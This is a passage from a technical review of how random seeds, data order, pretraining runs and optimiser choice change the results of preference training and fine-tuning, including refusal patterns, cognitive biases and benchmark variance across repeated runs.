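In one set of twelve models, pairs that differed only in the post-training seed had an average raw correlation of 0.930. Correcting for reliabilities of 0.945 raises this to 0.930/0.945 = 0.984. For pairs from different pretraining runs in the same set, the correction raises the raw correlation from 0.767 to about 0.81.

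Chang and colleagues also repeated the post-training of those twelve models with the same seeds, changing only how the work was spread across processors. The raw correlation between each model and its repeat averaged 0.945, and the corrected correlation was 0.9999. Since the correction gives almost exactly 1 for models that should behave alike, the 0.984 probably reflects a small but real effect of example order.

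### A new run changes the pattern of refusals

The table below shows the corrected correlations across all 25 data recipes. The last column squares each correlation to give the share of the variation in one model's refusal rates that a straight-line prediction from the other model's rates would explain.

| What differs between the two models | Corrected correlation | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
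| Post-training seed only | 0.984 | 97% |
| Pretraining run, same data recipe | 0.811 | 66% |
| Pretraining run and data recipe | 0.779 | 61% |

A new pretraining run lowers the correlation by 0.173, and new pretraining data lowers it by only another 0.032. The three kinds of pair ranked in the same order for all 25 recipes. Smaller models gave similar results. On the recipe that Chang and colleagues studied most closely, a new pretraining run lowered the correlation by 0.171 at 1 billion parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.204 at 150 million.

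The runs may differ more than the correlation of 0.811 suggests, because some prompts are easy for any model to refuse and others are hard, which makes all the models look somewhat alike. On a subset of 1,212 prompts, Chang and colleagues could estimate and subtract much of this general difficulty. The drop from a new pretraining run then grew from 0.210 to 0.525.

The pattern of refusals is distinctive enough to identify which pretraining run a model came from. For each model with one post-training seed, Chang and colleagues looked for the best match among 75 models with the other seed, one from each pretraining run. They found the right run in all 75 cases, and with a random set of only 50 prompts they still found it 98% of the time. They had much more difficulty identifying the data recipe of a run that was new to the matching procedure, and succeeded in 24 of 50 cases.

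The data had a small effect partly because all 25 recipes compared come from five collections that consist largely of web text (C4, DCLM, Dolma, Falcon and FineWeb). A very different corpus, or one with all harmful material removed, might change the pattern of refusals more.

### Data and the overall refusal rate

Pretraining data mattered much more for how often a model refused. Chang and colleagues divided the variance in the overall rate among the 150 models into three parts:

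| Source of variation | Share of variance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Data recipe | 49% | 12% to 70% |
| Pretraining run within a recipe | 32% | 16% to 59% |
| Post-training seed | 19% | 11% to 37% |

The intervals are too wide to tell whether the data recipe or the pretraining run matters more. Even so, the post-training seed clearly matters more for the overall refusal rate than for the pattern of refusals. Changing the order of the examples can make a model somewhat more or less likely to refuse in general, while the ranking of the prompts stays almost the same.

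This variation makes it risky to judge pretraining data from one model. The overall rate of a single model typically lay 3.4 percentage points from the average for its recipe, while the standard deviation between the recipes' averages was 3.5 points. When Chang and colleagues compared one model from each of two recipes, the order was the reverse of that given by the six-model averages 23% of the time. Averaging three pretraining runs per recipe would reduce the typical error from 3.4 to 2.0 points.

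### Repeating a pretraining run from its own seed

Chang and colleagues tested whether reusing a pretraining seed would reproduce the model. They repeated one of the released runs twice on their own machines, with identical initial weights and the same data order. Each repeat took about four days on eight processors.

After post-training with four seeds each, the three versions had an average corrected correlation of only 0.844. On the same data recipe, the correlation was 0.814 between runs with different seeds and 0.985 between copies of a single run. Sharing a seed therefore closed about 18% of the gap between those two figures.

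Even that small advantage is uncertain, because only three pretraining seeds were available. It disappeared on harmless prompts, where the versions with the same seed agreed less (0.819) than runs with different seeds (0.851).

The repeats diverged because of rounding errors, as did the reward models trained five times with seed 42. In a short test with one seed, nearly all the weight matrices differed after one step, by about 2.5 parts in a million. After 100 steps the difference was about 2%. By the end of the full run, the distance between the weights of the first repeat and those of the original was 94% of the distance between the original and a run with a different seed.

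A pretraining seed controls the initial weights and the data order, and neither had a detectable effect on its own. Chang and colleagues trained one model with the initial weights of run 1 and the data order of run 2, and another with the reverse combination. Pairs that shared only the initial weights and pairs that shared only the data order both reached 0.822, while pairs that shared neither reached 0.823. The comparison uses only four pretrained models, so it could miss a small effect.

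In the two-weight example, two runs with the same random start would agree exactly. In pretraining, tiny differences grow until the shared start has almost no visible effect on the models' refusals. For their refusals to agree, two models need to start from the same pretrained model.

Rounding has no such effect in post-training. The twelve repeated models had different rounding too, and their refusals were indistinguishable from those of the originals. Post-training starts from weights that already work and uses small learning rates, which probably keeps the repeats close together. The repeats' weights ended about a quarter as far apart as those of models with different post-training seeds.

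### How far the refusal results reach

The labelling model often marked refusals as compliance. Its labels gave the 150 models a compliance rate of 53%, but Chang and colleagues reduced the estimate to 28% after checking a sample by hand. Such errors could also inflate the agreement between copies of one run, since the copies write nearly identical answers and the labelling model may mislabel both in the same way.

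To test this, two of the researchers labelled 1,200 answers from four models without knowing which model had written each one. With their labels, the uncorrected correlation was still higher between copies of one run than between different runs, by 0.156. The difference was 0.203 with the labelling model's labels for the same answers. The interval around the human figure runs from 0.036 to 0.294, so the human labels are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

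All the models come from one family, have at most 1 billion parameters, and went through the same post-training recipe. Chang and colleagues did replace the safety examples in supervised fine-tuning with examples from other public sources, and the effect of sharing a run barely changed (0.178 against 0.175). They did not vary the DPO stage or report separate results for models before and after it.

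The examples meant to teach refusal are in the supervised stage. None of the sources of the preference pairs is labelled as safety data, although about 14,500 pairs reuse prompts from the safety examples. The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of supervised fine-tuning and DPO, so its result can't be attributed to preference training alone.

The figure of 0.984 also applies only to changes in example order and could be lower with a low-rank adapter or a new output layer.

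### Exchanging the instruction data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, asked a similar question about cognitive biases, the systematic departures from rational judgement that psychologists study in people. One example is anchoring, where an irrelevant number in the question pulls the answer towards it. Their models were trained with supervised fine-tuning on instructions, without preference pairs.

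Itzhak and colleagues took two pretrained models whose fine-tuned versions show different biases, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. Developers had fine-tuned OLMo on an instruction set called Tulu-2 and T5 on one called Flan. They trained each model on both sets, using low-rank adapters and three seeds for each combination, for twelve models in total. If biases come from the instructions, each model should show the other's biases when trained on the other's instruction set.

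For each of 32 biases, they compared a model's answers to a neutral question with its answers to a version designed to trigger the bias. The score runs from −1 to 1, and zero means no systematic effect. The clearest case is belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable and not by whether it follows. These are the average scores over three seeds on valid arguments:

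| Starting model | Trained on Tulu-2 | Trained on Flan |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | −0.20 | −0.23 |
| T5-11B | 0.08 | 0.10 |

Swapping the instructions changed the score by 0.02 or 0.03, while swapping the starting model changed it by about 0.3. However, Itzhak and colleagues chose this bias because the original fine-tuned models differed on it, so it is not typical of the 32 biases.

The researchers compared the models on all the biases at once by treating each model's 32 scores as a point in space and measuring the distances between points. The average distance was 1.18 between models with the same starting model and 1.33 between models with different ones. When the models were grouped by instruction data instead, the averages were 1.24 for the same data and 1.28 for different data.

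They also computed silhouette scores, which are near 1 when groups are compact and well separated and near 0 when they overlap. Grouping by starting model scored 0.104 and grouping by instruction data scored 0.028. Grouping by starting model therefore gave better separation, but those groups still overlapped heavily.

Part of the overlap comes from the seeds. When Itzhak and colleagues trained OLMo on Tulu-2 with three different seeds, its scores for status quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are, were −0.53, −0.44 and +0.27. T5 trained on Flan scored −0.04, −0.08 and +0.67 for in-group bias, a preference for members of one's own group. For both models, accuracy on a general knowledge test stayed within about a point between seeds.

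Many other biases varied much less, and Itzhak and colleagues describe the overall effect of the seed as moderate. For an individual bias, though, the seed can matter more than the starting model. The seeds here also controlled more than those in the refusal experiment, since they set the adapter's random initial weights as well as the order of the examples.

The main weakness is that the twelve models come from only two starting models, which differ in size and architecture as well as in pretraining data. Itzhak and colleagues repeated the analysis on six models that other groups had fully fine-tuned from Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. With more detailed scores, grouping by starting model again gave a higher silhouette score (0.096) than grouping by instruction data (0.014). This makes it less likely that the first result was peculiar to OLMo and T5, but "pretraining" still covers every difference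 between one company's model and another's.

### Two meanings of initialisation

In preference training, "initialisation" can mean the trained model that the run starts from or the random weights from which that model was pretrained. There is strong evidence that the starting model matters, because reward scores, refusals and cognitive biases all depended on it when the tuning data stayed the same. Evidence that the initial random weights matter is lacking, since sharing them made no detectable difference to refusals.

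The traits a starting model passes on also have more than one source. The contrast between Llama and Gemma recurs across versions and sizes, which suggests that it comes from something shared within each family, such as data or design. The sizes are not fully independent, though, because developers sometimes derive a small model from a larger one. The refusal patterns of the DataDecide models, however, differ between runs that share data and design. Itzhak and colleagues could not separate the effects of data and design from variation between runs, because they had only one pretraining run of each model. Fine-tuning before the preference stage is another source, as the spread among Llama-based reward models shows.

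Such differences can survive DPO because its loss measures each policy against its own reference model. The loss depends on how much training changes the odds between two answers, regardless of the starting odds. Suppose one starting model gives the chosen and rejected answers equal probability, and another makes the rejected answer 1,000 times as likely as the chosen one. With β = 0.1, a margin of 0.5 means training has multiplied the odds of the chosen answer by e⁵, or about 148. The chosen answer is now about 148 times as likely as the rejected one under the first model, but under the second the rejected answer is still almost 7 times as likely as the chosen one. Both models have the same loss on the pair, 0.474.

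A reward model has no reference model in its loss, so this explanation does not apply to the Llama and Gemma experiment. There, training builds the scores from the starting model's features. Two sets of features can separate the chosen answers from the rejected ones equally well and still lead to different scores for "Freedom" and "Love".

Solver bias in the strict sense requires the final models to fit their training data equally well. None of the three experiments reports a comparison of training losses, so it is unknown whether their models did. If the Llama-based reward model fitted the Skywork pairs better than the Gemma-based one, part of the gap between the two models could reflect how much each had learned from those pairs.

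The pretraining runs come closer to meeting the requirement. Across the DataDecide models, the loss on held-out text had a standard deviation of 0.0125 between seeds, and the average for the main recipe was 2.66. Chang and colleagues thus started from models that predicted text almost equally well, but after identical post-training the models refused noticeably different requests.

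## Repeating a preference run with a new seed or data order

Repeating a DPO run with a new seed changes only the order of the pairs and, if the run uses a low-rank adapter, the adapter's random matrix. Several studies from 2026 repeated such runs, and their results give a rough idea of how much the trained policies differ.

### Five runs each of DPO, IPO and SimPO

After comparing reward models across seeds, Melikidze and colleagues did the same for policies. They trained the supervised version of Tulu 3 8B on UltraFeedback pairs by DPO, with AdamW and low-rank adapters. Five runs used different seeds, and five more all used seed 42. They also trained five IPO models and five SimPO models with different seeds, presumably on the same pairs. SimPO is a variant of DPO that uses no reference model and scores an answer by its average log-probability per token.

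The table gives the average gain over the starting model on four benchmarks, on a scale from 0 to 1, followed by standard deviations across the five runs. AlpacaEval 2 uses a language model to judge open-ended answers.

| Runs | Average gain | SD, mathematics | SD, instructions | SD, truthfulness | SD, AlpacaEval 2 | SD of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, five seeds | 0.035 | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.003 |
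| DPO, seed 42 five times | 0.035 | 0.003 | 0.011 | 0.000 | 0.008 | 0.004 |
| IPO, five seeds | 0.106 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.036 | 0.011 |
| SimPO, five seeds | 0.095 | 0.011 | 0.009 | 0.006 | 0.036 | 0.015 |

With DPO, the average varied no more between new seeds than between repeats of seed 42, so rounding errors could account for the whole spread. But with only five runs of each kind, the true spread between seeds could still be about twice the spread between repeats. In the reward models, the overall score varied nearly three times as much between new seeds as between repeats. A likely reason is that a reward model has a randomly initialised output layer, which a DPO policy lacks.

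IPO's and SimPO's results varied four to five times as much between runs as DPO's, but their average gains were also about three times as large. The standard deviation is 9% of the average gain for DPO, 10% for IPO and 16% for SimPO. IPO's extra variation comes almost entirely from AlpacaEval 2, where its gain was 0.304 and DPO's was 0.028. On the other three benchmarks, IPO varied about as little as DPO.

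If SimPO's scores on the four benchmarks varied independently from run to run, their average would have a standard deviation of about 0.010. The reported value is 0.015, which is close to the maximum possible given the four separate standard deviations, so the scores must have risen and fallen together. Some SimPO runs were therefore better than others on all four benchmarks, and testing them on more benchmarks of this kind would not have averaged the difference away.

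Melikidze and colleagues treat a difference of at least 0.008 in the average as significant. That threshold is more than two standard deviations for DPO but less than one for IPO or SimPO, so it is too lenient for comparing models trained with either of those two methods.

DPO runs may agree with each other partly because DPO tends to keep a model close to its starting point. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used supervised fine-tuning to give eleven copies of Llama-3.1-8B different political leanings. On survey questions that divide Democrats and Republicans, the copies' share of answers on the Democratic side ranged from 0 to 0.99. Further DPO on a balanced set of pairs left each copy's share close to where it had been, whereas further supervised fine-tuning on roughly balanced data brought all eleven to about one half. Runs that start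 from the same model share whatever DPO leaves unchanged, so a new seed has less scope to make them differ.

### When the new seed also changes the pairs

In some experiments, a new seed also changes which pairs the model trains on. Melikidze and colleagues mainly study software that picks two answers to each prompt for comparison, guided by a scoring network that it trains along the way. They kept the candidate answers and their quality ratings fixed and repeated the selection with five seeds for each of two methods: DRTS, which chooses partly at random, and DeltaUCB, which follows a fixed rule.

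DPO on the selected pairs gave average gains of 0.114 for DRTS and 0.101 for DeltaUCB, each with a standard deviation of 0.006. The standard deviation is twice that found with fixed pairs, but the gains are about three times as large, so randomness in the choice of pairs did not make the benefit of DPO much less predictable.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) used DPO to train a model for a more specialised task. The task is to reconstruct a text from an internal activation, a list of numbers that a language model computes while reading the text. Another model then answers questions about the text's gist or details using only the reconstruction.

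Over five seeds, DPO raised the gist score by an average of 0.089 (standard deviation 0.010) and the detail score by 0.070 (standard deviation 0.009). Each standard deviation is again roughly a tenth of the gain. Zhao and colleagues apparently repeated the supervised stage with each seed too. That stage produces the candidate answers for the preference pairs, so both the starting model and the pairs probably varied. They measured each gain against the supervised model with the same seed, which removes some of the variation between starting models.

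The average gain was positive for all six kinds of text in the test, but it was smallest for Wikipedia, where it also varied most between seeds relative to its size. The figure of 0.089 is therefore a good guide to another run's overall result, but a poorer guide to its result on Wikipedia.

### Equal averages from different answers

An average score shows only the net effect of a new seed. If a rerun corrects 60 wrong answers and gets 60 previously correct ones wrong, the score stays the same even though 120 answers have changed. Scoring different kinds of question separately can reveal some of these changes.

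*CaveBench* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports such scores for a test of physical reasoning. A model sees images from inside an apparatus and must work out which controls someone operated outside it, in a sequence of one to six events. An answer counts as correct only if every event is right. Lin and colleagues started from one supervised version of Qwen3.5-9B and trained two models with SimPO, on 1,076 preference pairs, and two with KTO, which learns from single answers labelled as good or bad. The two runs of each method used different seeds. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

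| Events | Questions | Supervised model | KTO, run 1 | KTO, run 2 | SimPO, run 1 | SimPO, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 190 | 78.9 | 85.3 | 87.4 | 87.4 | 86.3 |
| 2 | 190 | 62.6 | 75.8 | 73.7 | 72.6 | 72.6 |
| 3 | 200 | 47.5 | 67.0 | 69.0 | 65.0 | 66.5 |
| 4 | 200 | 35.0 | 35.0 | 41.5 | 57.0 | 55.0 |
| 5 | 200 | 21.0 | 12.5 | 19.0 | 32.0 | 33.0 |
| 6 | 200 | 20.0 | 14.5 | 14.5 | 31.5 | 32.0 |
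| All | 1,180 | 43.7 | 47.8 | 50.3 | 57.2 | 57.2 |

The two KTO runs differ by 2.5 points overall but by 6.5 points on questions with four events. Run 1 scored 35.0% on these questions, the same as the supervised model, so a researcher who saw only that run would conclude that KTO did nothing for them. From run 2 alone, the same researcher would report a clear improvement. Run 2 answered 30 more questions correctly in total, and questions with four or five events account for 26 of that difference.

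Those two gaps are not independent evidence, though, because Lin and colleagues made the questions by cutting the same 200 recorded episodes at different points. A model that misreads an early event may fail both versions of an episode.

The two SimPO runs each answered 675 questions correctly, but run 1 got four more of the four-event questions right than run 2 and three fewer of the three-event questions. Runs with equal scores at a single level may also have solved different questions. Both KTO runs solved 29 of the 200 six-event questions, which could be the same 29 or as many as 58 different ones.

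Agreement on individual inputs is therefore stronger evidence of similar policies than equal averages. In the refusal experiment on DataDecide models, refusal rates had a correlation of 0.984 across prompts between models that differed only in post-training seed. However, that experiment used no adapters, and refusing is a simpler behaviour than solving a six-step problem.

### What two, three or five runs can establish

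Repeated runs provide estimates of a method's average result and the spread around it. If results are normally distributed, standard formulas give a 95% interval for each. The table shows these intervals as multiples of the standard deviation observed in the runs.

| Runs | Distance of the true average from the observed one | True standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | up to 9.0 | 0.45 to 32 |
| 3 | up to 2.5 | 0.52 to 6.3 |
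| 5 | up to 1.2 | 0.60 to 2.9 |
| 25 | up to 0.4 | 0.78 to 1.4 |

Two runs are enough to reveal variation, as with KTO, but too few to establish that results are stable. SimPO's matching overall scores of 57.2 are encouraging, but they leave the spread almost unknown. If the true standard deviation were one point, about one pair of runs in 18 would still land within 0.1 points of each other.

Both SimPO runs beat both KTO runs by at least 6.9 points overall. If the methods were equally good, both runs of a method named in advance would beat both runs of the other one time in six. With three runs of each method the chance falls to one in 20, and with five it falls to one in 252. The order of four runs is weak evidence by itself, so the case for SimPO depends on the size of the gap, which is nearly three times the difference between the KTO runs.

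Five runs are enough to measure an effect several times larger than the spread between runs. The interval around the average gain in Zhao and colleagues' gist score is 0.077 to 0.101, so there is no real doubt that DPO helped. Five runs can also separate DRTS from DeltaUCB, the two selection methods that Melikidze and colleagues tested, because the difference of 0.013 between them is more than three times its standard error.

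The gains are higher in the main comparison, which gives one figure per method (0.127 for DRTS and 0.120 for DeltaUCB). The DeltaUCB figure is about three standard deviations above the five-seed average. Different settings could explain the gap, and so could selection, because a researcher who tries many settings and reports the best run will tend to pick one that was also lucky.

The number of runs needed grows quickly as the gap between two methods shrinks. Sweeney (2026), in *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise*, gives the standard calculation. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap Δ at the 5% level, when single runs have standard deviation σ, each side needs about

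n = 15.7 × (σ/Δ)² runs.

For the threshold of 0.008 that Melikidze and colleagues use, this means 3 runs per side with DPO, 30 with IPO and 56 with SimPO. These figures treat the standard deviations as exact, but the true values could be 2.9 times the estimates from five runs, so more than eight times as many runs could be needed.

### Why the order of the pairs matters under AdamW

Two runs that process the same pairs in different orders add up almost the same gradients, so order matters very little with plain gradient descent. AdamW is more sensitive to order because it keeps a running average of gradients, and a gradient that enters the average early influences more steps.

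In this example, the optimiser takes two steps with a momentum of 0.9, AdamW's usual setting for its running average of gradients, but does not divide by recent gradient size. The average u starts at zero, and each step changes the weights by −ηu. The first gradient is a and the second is b, and we assume that neither depends on the small weight change between steps.

After the first gradient, u = 0.1a. After the second, u = 0.9 × 0.1a + 0.1b = 0.09a + 0.1b. The total movement is

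−η(0.1a + 0.09a + 0.1b) = −η(0.19a + 0.10b).

In the reverse order it is −η(0.10a + 0.19b). Swapping the gradients therefore changes the result by 0.09η(a − b), which is proportional to the learning rate. If u does not start at zero, its initial value adds the same amount to both results, so the difference between them stays the same.

Plain gradient descent gives each gradient a weight of one regardless of its position in the order, so the two totals are equal if the gradients stay fixed. But b changes slightly after the model takes a step along −a. This change is proportional to η, and the next step multiplies it by η again, so the two totals differ only by an amount proportional to η².

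The two-weight reward model makes the sizes concrete. Its training pairs had differences in accuracy and length of x₁ = (1, 0.2) and x₂ = (1, 0.5). At zero weights each pair pushes along half its feature difference. With plain gradient descent, whichever pair comes first raises the margin of the other, which then pushes a little less. To leading order, the two sequences end apart by

(η²/8)(x₁·x₂)(x₁ − x₂).

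With momentum, the final weights from the two orders differ by 0.045η(x₁ − x₂). In both cases, putting x₁ first leaves a slightly lower weight on length, because pair x₂ has the larger difference in length.

| Learning rate | Difference in length weight, gradient descent | Difference in length weight, momentum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00041 | 0.00135 |
| 0.01 | 0.0000041 | 0.000135 |

Reducing the learning rate tenfold shrinks the effect of order a hundredfold for gradient descent but only tenfold for momentum. The formula for gradient descent also contains the factor x₁·x₂, so swapping two pairs with no features in common has no effect at this level of approximation, whereas with momentum it still changes the result.

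Sweeney proves the general version for any optimiser whose memory spans a fixed number of steps. With momentum alone, the r-th of K gradients has weight 1 − 0.9^(K − r + 1). For AdamW mid-run, with the gradient-size divisor held constant, the weights fall from 0.815 for the first of 16 gradients to 0.100 for the last.

Sweeney tested the prediction by training repeatedly from one saved state of the model and optimiser, changing only the order of the data. The software reproduced every calculation exactly. The variance of the effect of order should grow as η² if the effect is proportional to η, and as η⁴ if it is proportional to η². The measured exponents were 1.83 for AdamW, 2.00 for momentum and 4.00 for plain stochastic gradient descent. When Sweeney lengthened the optimiser's memory in step with each reduction in the learning rate, the effect of order shrank as η², as it does without memory.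 These experiments did not use preference pairs, but the argument concerns the optimiser and does not depend on the loss.

The exponents describe how the effect shrinks with the learning rate, not how large it is at the end of a full run. With momentum and fixed gradients, the gradients' weights differ noticeably only near the end of the period under study. In a run of 1,000 steps, every gradient before the last 43 steps has a weight above 0.99, because the running average has had time to pass on nearly all of it. Sweeney's result therefore applies to a limited stretch of training, and he adds that independent reshuffling can average the effect out. A pair that loses influence by coming late in one stretch may come early in another.

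The learning-rate schedule also makes order matter, even with plain gradient descent. Melikidze and colleagues used a linear schedule, in which the learning rate rises during the first tenth of the run and then falls. If it falls to zero, a pair seen a quarter of the way through gets three times the learning rate of a pair seen three quarters of the way through. Here too, several passes in different orders would even out some of the difference.

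### Twenty-five orders on each side

Changing the data order can alter the weights only slightly and still decide a close comparison. Sweeney demonstrated this with supervised fine-tuning, not preference training. He fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B with low-rank adapters on two mixtures of mathematics and code, one split 50/50 and the other 70/30. He trained on each mixture 25 times with different shuffle seeds, for 512 AdamW steps per run. The table shows the difference in held-out loss between the mixtures. The last column applies the formula for the number of runs.

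| Learning rate | Average gap | SD between runs | Single-run comparisons with the opposite sign | Runs needed per side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | +0.00159 | 0.00111 | 16.5% | 8 |
| 0.0001 | +0.00083 | 0.00168 | 33.0% | 65 |
| 0.0002 | −0.00127 | 0.00422 | 43.7% | 174 |

At the highest learning rate, a developer who trained one model on each mixture would have had little more than an even chance of finding a difference with the same sign as the average difference. The spread between runs grew almost fourfold as the learning rate rose fourfold, which fits an effect proportional to η. This is only a rough check, because a higher learning rate also moves the model further and changes the gradients computed during training.

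Only the gap at the lowest learning rate is clearly different from zero. The average gap changes sign at the highest learning rate, but that gap of −0.00127 has a standard error of about 0.0012, so chance could easily have produced it. Even with 25 runs per side, the results do not establish that the better mixture depends on the learning rate.

All these gaps are very small, and Sweeney presents the test as a way to plan how many runs to make, not to choose between the mixtures. The lesson applies to preference training when two versions of a method score nearly the same. A gain of 0.035 with a standard deviation of 0.003, as in the DPO runs, is too large to change sign.

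### When the model writes its own training data

In DPO on a fixed dataset, an unlucky order delays a pair, but the model still sees it. In online reinforcement learning, the model may never see a particular answer, because the seed also affects which answers it trains on.

The effect can build up in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method of this kind. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and training raises the probability of those that score above the group's average and lowers the probability of the others. If all the answers score the same, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

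Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 10% of the time and writes eight answers per group. The chance that all eight are wrong is 0.9⁸, or 43%. Under one seed, the first group may contain a right answer, and training then raises the probability of that answer, say to 20%. The chance that the next group is all wrong falls to 17%. Under another seed, the first group may contain no right answer. Training on that group leaves the probability at 10%, so the next group again has a 43% chance of providing no training signal. Although both runs started from the same model and used the same questions, the first now has better training data.

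Mendi and Bent (2026) encountered the lack of a learning signal in *Why2Speak*. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B to follow a conversation and decide whether an assistant should speak or stay silent. The reward depended on whether the decision matched a known correct one, so this was not preference training. On prompts where the model was confidently wrong, all of its sampled decisions agreed, so it learned nothing from those prompts.

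Mendi and Bent also compared two rewards. One counted only correct decisions, and the other added a 30% bonus when a correct decision depended on the model's written reasoning, judged by whether cutting the reasoning short would have changed the decision. On a measure that gives speaking and silence equal weight, the starting model scored 0.536, the model trained only for correctness scored 0.520, and the model trained with the bonus scored 0.549.

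Mendi and Bent treat the three scores as indistinguishable because, when they repeated training with the same reward and different seeds, the results varied by at least as much as these scores differ. With only one run of each, the bonus would appear to turn a small loss into a small gain. They warn that when rewards are compared using a single run each, variation between seeds can look like an effect of the reward.

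A preference stage can also affect how much a model learns from its own samples afterwards. Liu and colleagues applied DPO and GRPO in both orders after supervised fine-tuning on the survey answers, then measured how far each model exaggerated the majority opinion in its training data. The exaggeration was weakest when GRPO followed DPO and remained strong when DPO came last. They suggest that DPO makes a model confident in one answer, so GRPO then draws nearly identical samples and the model learns little from them. They did not test this explanation directly, but it follows from the way GRPO computes its updates. It also implies that a stage with fixed pairs can limit how much randomness affects a later stage, because a model that nearly always gives the same answer will sample nearly the same data under any seed.

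## Changing the optimiser in full-size post-training

New seeds can't expose a tendency that every run shares. To find one, an experimenter has to change the training procedure, and the optimiser is the obvious part to change. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers judge optimisers too much by their speed, and that the choice of optimiser also affects what kind of solution a neural network learns. They add that this matters especially for large pretrained models, because someone fine-tuning one can't change its architecture but can still choose the optimiser.

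Pascanu and colleagues draw their evidence from small networks that recognise handwritten digits. In one experiment, a network with a single hidden layer learned three versions of the task in turn, each with the pixels shuffled differently. They compared SGD (stochastic gradient descent, plain gradient descent on small batches), AdamW and Shampoo, an optimiser that takes account of how changing one weight affects the gradient of another. They tuned each optimiser separately, and in each of ten trials all three started from identical weights. After the third version, the Shampoo networks had the highest average accuracy across all three. Because training on each version stopped according to test error, they attribute this advantage to less forgetting. The Shampoo networks' activations also had a lower effective rank, meaning they varied along fewer directions.

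In another experiment, a network learned the digits in pairs, first 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on. With Adam it ended up accurate only on the last pair, while with Shampoo it kept some accuracy on earlier ones. Lowering Adam's learning rate did not help, so larger steps were probably not the only reason the network forgot more with Adam.

Researchers can also design an optimiser to produce a particular kind of solution. Pascanu and colleagues suggest multiplying each weight's gradient by a power of the weight's size. If the power is one, a weight of 0.01 moves a hundredth as far as a weight of 1 with the same gradient. Small weights then tend to stay near zero, so researchers can delete them afterwards, but training becomes slower and harder to tune. Pascanu and colleagues concede that reparameterising the model can have the same effect. For example, replacing each positive weight θ by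 φ² and running gradient descent on φ in small steps changes θ by −4ηθg per step, where η is the learning rate and g is the gradient with respect to θ.

None of these experiments uses preference data, and all the networks are tiny and start from random weights. The experiments show that the optimiser can change what a network learns, but they don't indicate how large the effect is when preference training starts from a language model that is already trained.

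### Four optimisers on the same preference pairs

*Orthogonal Witness Control for Muon Optimization via Sigmoid Spectral Reshaping* (2026) makes the most direct comparison on preference data. It trains a supervised version of Mistral 7B by DPO on UltraFeedback with AdamW, Muon, and two relatives of Muon (HTMuon and the paper's own Soren).

The three Muon-like methods differ in how they change the strengths of the patterns in a gradient matrix. Muon sets them all to one. HTMuon raises each strength to a small power, so stronger patterns stay slightly stronger. The researchers used a power of 0.125 in pretraining, which turns strengths of 2 and 1 into 1.09 and 1. Soren applies the sigmoid function σ to each strength.

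| Optimiser | HellaSwag | ARC | MMLU | TruthfulQA | Winogrande | GSM8K | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 80.69 | 61.09 | 51.09 | 45.32 | 76.40 | 30.93 | 57.59 |
| Muon | 81.89 | 61.95 | 55.07 | 49.56 | 77.35 | 31.69 | 59.59 |
| HTMuon | 81.85 | 61.86 | 55.13 | 49.52 | 76.95 | 31.31 | 59.44 |
| Soren | 83.25 | 62.46 | 57.21 | 49.54 | 77.74 | 36.32 | 61.09 |

These benchmarks test common sense, knowledge, truthfulness and school mathematics. They don't measure whether a model has learned the preferences in UltraFeedback. That would require testing its accuracy on held-out pairs or having a judge evaluate its answers.

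The researchers print a margin of error after each score without defining it, and they report no number of seeds. For AdamW on GSM8K the margin is 1.27 points. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so a score of 30.93% has a sampling error of

√(0.3093 × 0.6907 / 1319) = 0.0127,

or 1.27 points. The margins therefore reflect the limited number of test questions and contain no information about how much a second training run would differ.

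Variation between seeds is probably too small to explain the gap between AdamW and Muon, though. In the DPO runs by Melikidze and colleagues, the average over four benchmarks had a standard deviation of 0.3 points between seeds. If the same holds here, the 2.0-point gap between AdamW and Muon is far outside the noise. The 0.15-point gap between Muon and HTMuon is smaller than that standard deviation, and confirming it would take about 63 runs with each optimiser.

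The learning rates are a bigger problem. The researchers tried the same three values for every optimiser (1, 4 and 5 times 10⁻⁷) and kept the one with the best validation result, but equal learning rates do not produce equal steps. As the researchers write Muon's rule, a step is the learning rate times a matrix whose singular values are all one. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, as in Mistral 7B, the typical entry is then 1/√4096, or about 0.016, compared with about 0.2 for AdamW. At the same learning rate, AdamW would move each of these weights about 13 times as far as Muon, unless the code contains a scaling factor that the written rule omits.

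The comparison also lacks scores for the starting model. DPO on UltraFeedback is not meant to teach school mathematics or general knowledge, so a higher score could mean that an optimiser taught the model more or that it damaged less of the model's existing knowledge. An optimiser that takes smaller steps would tend to do less damage. The researchers found similar gaps after supervised fine-tuning of a different model, Qwen2.5-3B, with averages of 61.82 for AdamW, 63.14 for Muon, 63.33 for HTMuon and 64.82 for Soren. The cause of these gaps is therefore probably not specific to preference pairs.

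Soren's lead over Muon is hard to attribute to the sigmoid. The sigmoid maps each pattern's strength, which is never negative, to a value between 0.5 and 1, so the strongest pattern gets at most twice the step of the weakest. If the strengths are far below one, they all become about 0.5 (0.1 becomes 0.525), and Soren's exact rule is nearly the same as Muon with half the learning rate. GSM8K alone accounts for half of the 1.5-point lead. A different step size, the code's approximation of the sigmoid, and a lucky run could all have contributed.

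The experiment therefore shows that changing the optimiser and its settings can move benchmark scores after DPO by several points. It does not show whether the four models would choose different answers to a new preference pair.

### Similar training loss, different results on new pairs

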